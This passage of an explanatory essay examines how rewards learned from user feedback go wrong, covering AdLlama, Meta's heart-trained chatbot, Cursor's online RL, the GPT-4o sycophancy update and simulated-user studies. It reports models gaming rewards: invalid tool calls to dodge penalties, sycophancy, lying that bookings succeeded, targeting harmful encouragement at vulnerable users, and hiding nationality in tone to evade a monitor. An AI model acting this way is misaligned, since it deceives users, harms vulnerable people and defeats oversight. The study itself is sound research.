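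A later critique, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that good timing isn't enough, because traders themselves can create a confounder. Suppose a proposal to put a giant bronze bull in Times Square would slightly reduce welfare. If traders believe a market would approve such a luxury only in good times, approval becomes a sign of good times, and contracts that pay out after approval become more valuable.

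In an invented example, welfare is 100 in good times and 60 in bad times, which are equally likely, and the bull reduces it by 2. If the market approves the bull 90% of the time in good times and 10% in bad, average welfare is 94 after approval and 64 after rejection, so the bull appears to add 30. Deciding 5% of cases by coin flip hardly helps, because the averages only change to 93.2 and 64.8.

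Chen and colleagues' weighting can reveal the effects of policies here and still let people act on them, so the critique goes too far in concluding that no payment scheme can do both. If a coin flip decides 5% of cases, a proposal that the market favours passes 97.5% of the time and one that it opposes passes 2.5% of the time. Dividing by these probabilities gives good and bad times equal weight again, and the averages become 78 with the bull and 80 without it. The organiser can still follow the market in 97.5% of cases. Dynomight's theorem against clever payments doesn't cover this scheme, because it assumes that the market always cancels bets below a certain price.

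The scheme is expensive, however. It multiplies the scores by 40 whenever a proposal passes against the market's advice, and the city occasionally has to build the bull. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a cheaper rule that randomly rejects about 5% of the changes the market would have approved. No proposal that the market opposed would pass, but Hanson acknowledges that the estimates of welfare after approval could still be biased.

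Settling bets only in the random cases also has a weakness, because manipulators rarely risk losing money. Suppose officials decide 1% of contracts by coin flip and otherwise usually choose the firm with the higher price. In an example from the critique, a bad contractor who props up its own price wins 79% of the time and has money at risk only 0.5% of the time. It could profitably spend up to about 160 times the value of the contract on manipulation. Multiplying the payouts by 200 would restore the expected cost of manipulation, but every honest trader would then need enough money to cover losses 200 times as large.

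## Rewards learned from past records of clicks and reactions

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every output the model tries, but real outcomes often arrive too slowly or too rarely to provide one. Companies with large records of past results therefore often train a reward model on these records to predict how people would respond to a text. They then train the generator to write texts that the reward model scores highly.

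The generator chooses its own outputs, so they are interventions, but nobody outside the company responds to them during training. A reward model instead predicts the score from past records, so any confounding in those records can affect the score. Suppose the reward model has learned the charities' record perfectly but has no information about fame. It gives short letters a score of 0.55 and long ones 0.25. The table shows what happens when a generator that initially writes short and long letters equally often is trained on these scores.

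| Training | Short letters | Average score | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| One round, weighting letters by score | 69% | 0.46 | 0.381 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 95% | 0.54 | 0.355 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0.55 | 0.350 |

The score rises with every increase in selection strength while the success rate falls. To detect this problem, the developer would have to send some of the generator's own letters. Testing the reward model on more letters from the same record would not reveal it, because the model predicts those letters' results correctly.

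### Comparing texts within one advertisement

A Meta tool suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. Its first language models, released from November 2023, learned to imitate rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes training a successor, AdLlama, on records of clicks. AdLlama has 7 billion parameters and started from one of the imitation models.

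The number of clicks on an ad depends on its image, audience and product as well as its text. A reward model that scored texts one at a time might learn that words about food attract clicks, when people are clicking because they like restaurant ads. To avoid this, the researchers used records from an older tool that let advertisers try several human-written texts in the same ad. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, and formed about 7 million pairs of texts that shared an image, a title and targeting criteria. In each pair, they marked the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the winner.

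The same method would work for the charities if each one sent both kinds of letter. Long letters would then do better at both kinds of charity. Nobody would need to record which charities were famous, because fame would be the same on both sides of each comparison.

The reward model gives each text a score r, and training fits the scores to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

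Anything that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out. The pairs record only which text won, so the scores reflect how reliably a text wins, not how many extra clicks it brings.

The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs. Even a perfect model would miss some winners, because chance decides many of the pairs. For example, if two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.3% and 2,000 views each, the better text gets more clicks only about 71% of the time. The researchers also tried scoring texts one at a time, but this was worse at ranking similar texts.

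They then trained the generator with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximise

average score − β × KL divergence − α × length.

The researchers added the last term, a penalty for each token, because the model tended to write longer and longer ads. Even with both penalties, the score kept rising as the text became irrelevant or repetitive, so the researchers chose an earlier version of the model, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgments. This failure had a cause other than confounding. The generator had found texts that the reward model scored too highly, probably because they were unlike the human-written ads it had learned from.

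Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It randomly gave 17,217 of them AdLlama and the others the newer imitation model. They created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), an increase from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for this difference. A simpler comparison of total clicks and views, without adjusting for differences between advertisers, gave rates of 3.04% and 3.44%.

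Advertisers were randomly assigned to a model, so this is a causal estimate, even though the reward came from old records. But it measures the effect of offering advertisers AdLlama, which is broader than the effect of its wording. Advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions, and those with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations (an average of 19.9 versus 16.8) for about the same number of ads. More variations give Meta's delivery system more to choose from, which could raise the click-through rate even if the wording were no better. The trial also had no group using a model trained on one-at-a-time scores, so it doesn't show how much the paired comparisons helped.

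### Who sees each text

Jiang and colleagues say that the pairs let them attribute a difference in clicks directly to the text, which would be true if the same kinds of people saw both texts. But the tool that supplied the pairs was designed to find the most engaging text, and Meta's delivery system predicts which ad will suit which user. Jon Loomer's *How Many Primary Text Variations Should You Provide?* quotes a message from Meta telling advertisers that more text options help "personalize your ad for each person who sees it". If one text is shown to people who click on ads more often, it can win its pair even if it is dull.

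Researchers call this divergent delivery. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, observed it in a Facebook experiment with recruitment ads for the City of Detroit. All the ads targeted adults aged 18 to 40 living near the city, but women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for work in a domestic violence unit and 47.4% of those who saw ads for patrol officers. Reweighting the results by gender would not have solved the problem, because gender was one of the few characteristics the experimenters could check, and the delivery system uses many others that Facebook doesn't report.

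Braun and Schwartz also show how the better ad can lose, using an invented example in which an ad based on words competes with one based on numbers for an audience of "poets" and "quants". Lift is the number of extra responses an ad causes per 100 people who see it.

| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Lift among poets | 12 | 8 |
| Lift among quants | 31 | 29 |
| Quants' share of the ad's viewers | 42% | 74% |
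| Overall lift | 20 | 24 |

The words ad works better for both groups, but the numbers ad looks better overall because the delivery system shows it to more quants, who respond more to either ad. This is Simpson's paradox again, with the delivery system skewing the comparison as the charity's fame did. Such reversals are most likely when the ads differ little in effect and the groups differ a lot, which is often the case with two wordings of the same ad.

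Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured the problem at Meta, where most of them worked. They examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign. Across viewer characteristics, 22% of the differences between the two audiences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204 tests that compared people eligible to see a campaign with a random group who were not, only 0.16% of differences were that large.

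Some of the imbalance arose because advertisers had chosen different settings for the two versions, but it persisted in tests with the same goal, target audience, budget and bids. Among these tests, 14.4% of differences exceeded the threshold when the goal was purchases or similar actions, and 5.1% when the goal was to make people aware of the product. When the goal is an action, the system targets people who are likely to take it, and the people most likely to do so vary from ad to ad.

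For advertisers who want to isolate the effect of an ad's content, Burtch and colleagues recommend aiming for as many viewers as possible, fixing where the ads appear, showing each person the ad about once, and keeping everything else the same. Three past tests that came close to this setup had no differences above the threshold, and 17 others had very few. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field study of comments on social media, still treats divergent delivery as a key threat and adds precautions of its own.

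None of these tests used the tool that supplied AdLlama's training pairs, so we can't use the figures to determine how unbalanced those pairs were. Burtch and colleagues also point out that Meta intends different ads to reach different people, and that most advertisers want to know how an ad will perform with that targeting. By this argument, the clicks a text gets by attracting keen viewers should count in its favor.

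The argument is weaker for training a generator, because an ad's texts share a limited number of keen viewers. Suppose half of an ad's viewers are keen and click 5% of the time, while the other half click 1% of the time, whatever the wording. If 60% of text A's viewers are keen and 40% of text B's are, A has a click-through rate of 3.4% and B has 2.6%. A reward model would learn to favour texts like A. But if the advertiser replaced B with another text like A, the ad's overall click-through rate would still be 3%.

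The ten-week trial avoids this error within an advertiser's own ads because it counted them together, but some of the same effect could remain between advertisers. Both groups competed for the same Facebook users, so AdLlama's ads may have drawn keen viewers away from the other group's. Jiang and colleagues found no change in the number of views per advertiser, but the mix of viewers could have changed.

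### A chatbot trained on hearts

Chatbot companies have a similar record of how users react to messages. In Meta's chatbot, users can press and hold a message to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to get more hearts. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, often at the friendly end of a conversation.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up.

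A reward model was trained on a million messages, with enough extra examples of hearts to make up 10% of the data. It used up to ten turns of conversation to predict whether the user would give a message a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, the model's average score for each version's replies to 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried that version.

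The new training combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and training also used a KL penalty. Real users then sent at least a million prompts to each of the three resulting models.

| Weight on hearts | Change in predicted score | Change in real hearts | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
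|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +18% | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +33% | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The models trained for hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The model with the highest weight also overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye repeatedly.

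### Confounding or a proxy gap?

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. This may be due to confounding, since a user who has enjoyed a conversation and is about to leave may both prompt the chatbot's goodbye and leave the heart. If so, a goodbye in the middle of a conversation would not make a heart more likely. This explanation is an inference from the paper, which says only that the model exploited surface features correlated with positive feedback.

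The reward model could partly adjust for this because its input included the earlier conversation. If the user had typed "thanks, good night", that message explained the farewell. But an "ok" alone didn't show whether the user was satisfied or planning to leave.

Severe confounding should have made the real gains much smaller than the predicted ones. They were only somewhat smaller, and both predictions fall within the 95% confidence intervals for the real gains, which are about 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. This comparison is rough because the extra hearts in the training data changed the scale of the scores. The correlation of 0.95 also comes from live tests. It is imprecise because it covers only ten models, but a correlation this high would be surprising if the scores reflected only which users were already happy.

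However, these tests measure the average effect of everything the model changed, and goodbyes were a small part of it. The share of messages containing "bye" rose by 2.1 percentage points at the highest weight. Even if every added "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, total hearts would rise by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone. The reward could therefore be accurate for warmth but not for goodbyes, with little change in the overall result.

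The goodbyes may also have caused the hearts. If people use a heart to close a conversation, a chatbot could collect more of them by ending conversations sooner or asking fewer questions. The reward would then be correct about hearts, but hearts would be a poor measure of satisfaction, a problem called a proxy gap. To tell the two explanations apart, Meta could add a goodbye to a random selection of replies and compare how many hearts they get with the rest. If the goodbyes made no difference, the correlation in the record came from confounding, whereas if they brought more hearts, the problem is the proxy gap.

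For any output, the total error in the reward is the sum of two parts:

predicted score − wanted result = (predicted score − real effect on the measure) + (real effect on the measure − wanted result).

Confounding belongs to the first part, along with ordinary prediction errors such as AdLlama's high scores for repetitive text. The second part is the proxy gap. Better causal inference can shrink only the first part, and shrinking it may make the overall result worse. Suppose the charity from the letters example really wants donors who are still giving a year later.

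| | Short letter | Long letter |
|---|---|---|
| Score learned from the record | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Real chance of a gift | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Real chance of a lasting donor | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A confounded reward model scores short letters higher, and they happen to be the better choice. If the developer corrects only the confounding, the generator switches to long letters and the charity loses half of its lasting donors.

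The heart study found other signs of a proxy gap. The reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. It was also poor at telling true statements from false ones. The helpfulness score fell by 16% at the highest weight, although Han and colleagues attribute this to a limited optimisation budget, since optimising for hearts left less for the other goals. They suggest requiring a high helpfulness score before counting hearts, instead of adding the two rewards.

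The link between hearts and retention may not be causal. People who like a chatbot are more likely to give hearts and more likely to come back, so persuading them to give more hearts need not bring more of them back. The analysis controlled for how many prompts users sent and how many images they requested on the first day, but not for how much they liked the chatbot. The live results covered hearts but not retention, so they don't show whether getting more hearts would bring more users back.

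Clicks are also an imperfect proxy. Jiang and colleagues describe the click-through rate as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a reliable signal. But a text that arouses curiosity could get many clicks from people who don't intend to buy.

### Reweighting the record

When the confounder is in the record, a developer can correct the reward before training the generator. Inverse-propensity weighting is a standard method. The propensity is the probability that a given kind of charity sends a given kind of letter, and each letter counts 1/propensity times. Rare combinations therefore count for more. Applied to the record of 1,000 charities, the method gives these figures:

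| Letter and charity | Sent | Gifts | Propensity | Weighted gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, well-known | 450 | 270 | 0.9 | 300 |
| Short, unknown | 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Long, well-known | 50 | 35 | 0.1 | 350 |
| Long, unknown | 450 | 90 | 0.9 | 100 |

After weighting, each row stands for 500 letters, as if every charity had sent both kinds. Short letters have 350 gifts from 1,000 letters and long ones have 450, rates of 0.35 and 0.45. Back-door adjustment gave the same answer, because dividing by the propensity cancels the charities' preferences. A reward model fitted to the weighted record would score long letters higher.

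The result depends heavily on the rare cases. One more gift to an unknown charity that sent a short letter would raise the estimate for short letters from 0.35 to 0.36, while one more to a well-known charity would raise it by only about 0.001. If unknown charities never sent short letters, their propensity to send one would be zero, and no weight could make up for the missing data. The method also needs correct propensities. A developer who didn't know about the charities' fame would use 0.5 for every letter, and the weighted rates would still be 0.55 and 0.25.

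An advertising company could in principle record the probability that its system would show each text to each viewer. But as in a decision market, it would have to make some of the choices at random so that every text had a chance of being shown.

### Who reacts at all

Several recent methods instead use propensities to account for people who don't react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards based on whether users copy a chatbot's answer. A user copies an answer only if it is good and the user usually copies answers of that kind. People often copy facts into a document but rarely copy small talk, even when they enjoy it.

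Suppose 50% of factual answers satisfy the user and 40% of satisfied users copy them, while 80% of chatty answers satisfy the user and 5% of satisfied users copy them. Then users copy 20% of factual answers and 4% of chatty ones, so a reward model fitted to copying would favour the kind that satisfies fewer people. For an answer that nobody copied, the probability that it was nevertheless satisfying is

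satisfied × (1 − habit) / (1 − satisfied × habit),

which is 38% for factual answers and 79% for chatty ones. The method trains one network to estimate satisfaction and another to estimate the habit of copying. It uses this formula to count each uncopied answer as partly good and partly bad.

Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. They are hard to estimate because a log of copies gives only the share of users who are satisfied multiplied by the share of those who copy. A copying rate of 20% could mean that 50% of users are satisfied and 40% of those copy, or that 80% are satisfied and 25% copy. The log alone isn't enough to tell which is true. The experiments used existing datasets with explicit ratings and simulated which users would react, so they don't show how well the method separates satisfaction from the tendency to react in real logs.

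*CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, uses a related method that weights each reaction by the inverse of the probability that the user would give feedback on that response. This corrects for users who mostly react when they feel strongly. The method also allows for mistaken feedback, such as an accidental click. The paper reports improvements of 49.2% and 32.7% on two safety benchmarks.

Neither correction would help with the charity letters, because the record already shows the result of every letter. The bias comes from which charities chose which letters. A developer who calls a reward "causal" because it corrects for missing reactions may still be training on confounded reactions.

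Other researchers look for confounding between features of the text itself. If good answers in the record tend to be long, a reward model may score answers by length instead of quality. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a causal reward model to reduce this bias and others, including sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* has a similar aim and reports more robust rewards in mathematics and dialogue.

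*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) trains reward models on people's stated reasons as well as their choices. These models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when conditions differed from those in training. For example, if a donor explained that a letter was convincing because it named the village, the reward model would be less likely to give credit for the letter's length. But a donor who gave because the charity was famous might not say so.

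## Rewards taken from live users

A company can also release its model and score how people respond to the model's own outputs. Earlier writers' habits then don't affect which output each person sees, so the confounding in an old record disappears. What the model learns still depends on which response the company counts and how long it waits for that response.

### Code suggestions

Programmers who use the code editor Cursor see suggested edits from a model called Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward. The model earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

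0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the best policy shows a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

This kind of training needs results from the current version of the model, so Cursor kept releasing new versions. Releasing each one and collecting its results took 1.5 to 2 hours. The final model made 21% fewer suggestions than the older model and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had far fewer bad ones to reject. The older model already withheld suggestions when its confidence was low, so training made this behaviour more common.

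Cursor later extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding requests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), which Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, reports that Cursor can release a new version to users every five hours. In an A/B test, which compares versions on random groups of users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

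Two loopholes also appeared, one of them because Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Discarded examples received no reward or penalty, while failures with valid calls were penalised. Each penalty made those failures less likely and, because probabilities must sum to one, made the alternatives, including invalid calls, more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

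The second loophole was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, since Composer couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. Tab's reward is also zero when it does nothing, but programmers often wanted Tab to suggest nothing. Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits, so Cursor changed the reward. Coding assistants ask some questions even without this training, so it probably exaggerated a common behaviour. Broken calls may have been rare before training, but Jackson and colleagues give no starting rate for either behaviour.

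They argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch than simulated training does, because users who are trying to get work done will complain. This is convincing for failures that users notice quickly, because Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. It is less convincing for a security flaw that nobody finds for a year.

Other developers have been slower to train released models on their conversations with users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), for example, recommends doing this continually, but its experiments used a fixed dataset.

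### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

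Adding a reward based on user ratings can make a flattering reply score higher than a frank one, even if the original reward is unchanged. Suppose the original reward is 0.6 for the frank reply and 0.5 for the flattering one, while the ratings are 0.4 and 0.8. In a weighted average of the two, the flattering reply scores higher when the ratings have more than 20% of the weight.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward, so older conversations may have introduced some confounding. But real users in its A/B tests seemed to like the new model. This suggests that the update did increase approval, which points to a proxy gap.

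Tests on prepared questions also looked good, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user results were positive. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But the flattering model had also done well on a longer-term measure. According to a New York Times investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, managers overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back to the model. The Decoder, reporting on the same investigation,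 says daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI treats people coming back to ChatGPT as a sign that it is useful, but they may also come back because it agrees with them. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, and Fortune (2026) reports that some protested, calling its successor cold. Their attachment doesn't show whether the model was good for them.

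Users' immediate approval of a chatbot's responses may differ from their later judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs or make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs got more thumbs-up than average. Some users who had sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The ratings comparison is observational, so users whose conversations showed these signs may simply have been more generous raters.

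OpenAI's remark about holding sycophancy in check implies that GPT-4o already had the tendency, and OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time, so the update probably amplified an existing behaviour. OpenAI hasn't published rates of sycophancy from before and after the update, so it's unclear how common the behaviour was.

### Characters that keep people talking

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta measured engagement over a week. The main reward came from a model that predicted which replies paid annotators would judge more engaging. The researchers also predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but they used these predictions only to help select training examples because they found user signals too noisy for a larger role.

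Real users had more influence at the end of each cycle, when a seven-day A/B test compared the new version with the current one. After the public launch, seven of eight new versions raised engagement. The tests used two measures:

- breadth, the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged;
- depth, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all.

The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Depth can be misleading on its own, because the model influences which users stay and are counted in the average. Suppose 50 people send ten messages each and another 50 send two, an average of six. If the second group leaves, depth rises to ten, although the total falls from 600 messages to 500. Breadth would also fall, so versions that improved both measures probably raised engagement.

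Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies higher than those of the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, above the usual 50–65%. But a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher in only 43.7%, and depth fell by 2.9% with real users. The share of replies with emojis had also jumped, which suggests that the model had exploited a surface feature, as with the extra goodbyes in the heart-reaction study.

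The researchers noticed the problem from the emoji count and the fall in engagement. They changed the annotators' instructions and the training data, and now treat a win rate above 65% on a reward model as a warning. Engagement recovered in the next three versions. The first version's replies already contained emojis, but emojis were still more than three times as common in the last version, so training had increased their use.

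The live tests caught version 12 because it failed at the goal Meta was measuring. They would have missed a character that met that goal by making people lonely without it, because a week of engagement data can't show whether people value a companion or find it hard to leave.

### Simulated users who reward harm

Researchers can't ethically train a chatbot to manipulate vulnerable people, so they have simulated the users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that its developers had already trained for safety. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model played the users and rated the replies, and training made highly rated replies likelier and poorly rated ones less likely. There were four settings:

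- **Therapy:** the user wants to do something harmful and likes encouragement.
- **Booking:** a booking fails out of the user's sight, and the user dislikes hearing about the error.
- **Advice:** the user is unsure about doing something harmful and, after doing it, rates the conversation more highly.
- **Politics:** the user likes agreement.

Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged violence and drug use, falsely claimed that bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views. Before training, it had behaved almost entirely well, apart from giving some bad advice and having a fairly strong tendency to agree with users about politics. Training made the encouragement and false claims common and strengthened the political agreement.

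The researchers built the users' weaknesses into the simulation, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. The experiment shows what training does when some users reward harm, but not how many real users would.

The therapy setting was then changed so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others suitable advice. It told the two groups apart by their background descriptions, even when these didn't describe the 2% as gullible.

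Vulnerable users get little protection from being a small group, because a model can learn a different policy for each kind of user. Suppose vulnerable users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and sound advice 50% of the time, while other users approve of harmful encouragement 10% of the time and sound advice 60% of the time. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets the most approval by giving harmful encouragement to vulnerable users and sound advice to everyone else.

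| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Sound advice for everyone | 59.8% |
| Encouragement only for vulnerable users | 60.6% |

The targeted policy is best, though its advantage of 0.8 percentage points would be easy to miss in an overall average. Among vulnerable users, each round of imitating successes multiplies the odds of encouragement by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. By the takeover formula, encouragement that started at 1% of replies to these users would become the more common reply after eight rounds. This holds whether they make up 2% of the population or half of it, although a smaller group provides fewer examples to learn from.

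Safeguards gave mixed results. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out conversations that another model flagged as harmful worked better, but in the booking setting it replaced false claims of success with subtler steering, such as questions about whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and never did when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The researchers recommend inspecting conversations like those in training, since a general test may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

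### Competing for customers and voters

The next experiment used simulated users with no built-in preference for harm. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had two small language models write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 different people, who compared two drafts and chose one. One method trained the models to imitate the winning drafts. A second, called text feedback, also trained them to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou prompted the models to stay truthful.

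The paper's headline figures for sales and elections combine different models or training methods, so the table makes like-for-like comparisons using only text feedback. "Win rate" is how often the audience preferred the trained model's text to the original model's. The last two columns show how often another model flagged the text as misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
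|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it changed the death toll from 78 to 80.

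Most of these changes are small. The test set had 1,024 products, so Llama's increase in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches. The increase in Qwen's false posts, from about 17 to 49, is much more convincing, but Llama's false posts became less common. In all six cases, the original model already produced some falsehoods, and false outputs were still a minority after training.

Selection alone may not explain the largest increase. Choosing the better of two drafts can at most double the share of any kind of text, even if that kind always wins, but training Qwen to imitate winning posts raised its share of false posts to 3.97%, 2.4 times the original share. The excess over doubling is only about seven posts, so it could be chance. Or the model may have learned that readers like specific details and then got some of them wrong in new posts.

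El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who said they would be more likely to buy from the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is close to the model's win rate with the simulated customers, which supports the simulation, although nobody spent any money. The silicone claim might have scored worse if the measure had been product returns a month later.

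### Why several turns can favour changing the user

Waiting longer for the reward creates a problem when the model acts more than once. The reward for a later reply depends on the user's mood, beliefs and habits at that point, and the model's earlier replies can change all three. For example, a chatbot could either answer a request well or encourage the user to depend on it.

| First reply | Approval now | Approval next time | Total |
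|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the request | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Encourage dependence | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Training on the score for the first reply alone favours answering the request, while training on the total of both scores favours making the user dependent, because a dependent user is easier to please. If the second score has a weight of γ, training favours dependence whenever γ is above one third.

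Changing the user can be good. A tutor who makes a pupil struggle with an exercise may get a low rating today and a high one next month, so a longer horizon also rewards good teaching. But the total includes only the user's ratings, which can rise in the same way whether the user has learned more or become more dependent.

In the advice setting of Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model nudged the user towards a harmful action in the first turn, then received higher ratings in the second turn after the user had taken it. They also tried training over up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to increase the harm noticeably. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

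Training on single replies doesn't fully avoid the problem. Meta's model learned from single replies, but the company then compared versions by a week of engagement. Keeping the winner selects for anything the model does to users that raises engagement during that week. This selection was weak because Meta compared only eight versions, but a company that tested thousands would select much more strongly.

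### Short horizons with approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove the reward for such plans. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards,

while MONA maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The overseer, a person or another model, judges how useful the action seems for the future without seeing what it leads to. An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan, but only because each step looks sensible to the overseer. The researchers prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

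MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning were compared in three small environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote correct but very simple tests, which bad code could easily pass. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

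In the second, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more sceptically than a Welsh applicant's identical ones, and a monitor almost never flagged it. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

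The third was a grid game in which the agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box there. Ordinary training led the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes, but with MONA it pushed in only one.

These environments don't clearly show which behaviours were common before training. The coding model's starting behaviour was artificial because the researchers had told it to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. The loan model already tended not to mention nationality, but during training it began to hide that information in its tone. It did this even in one run where a mistake rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

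MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues say that learning a move like AlphaGo's move 37 this way would be difficult, if not impossible. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought better monitoring was enough for those.

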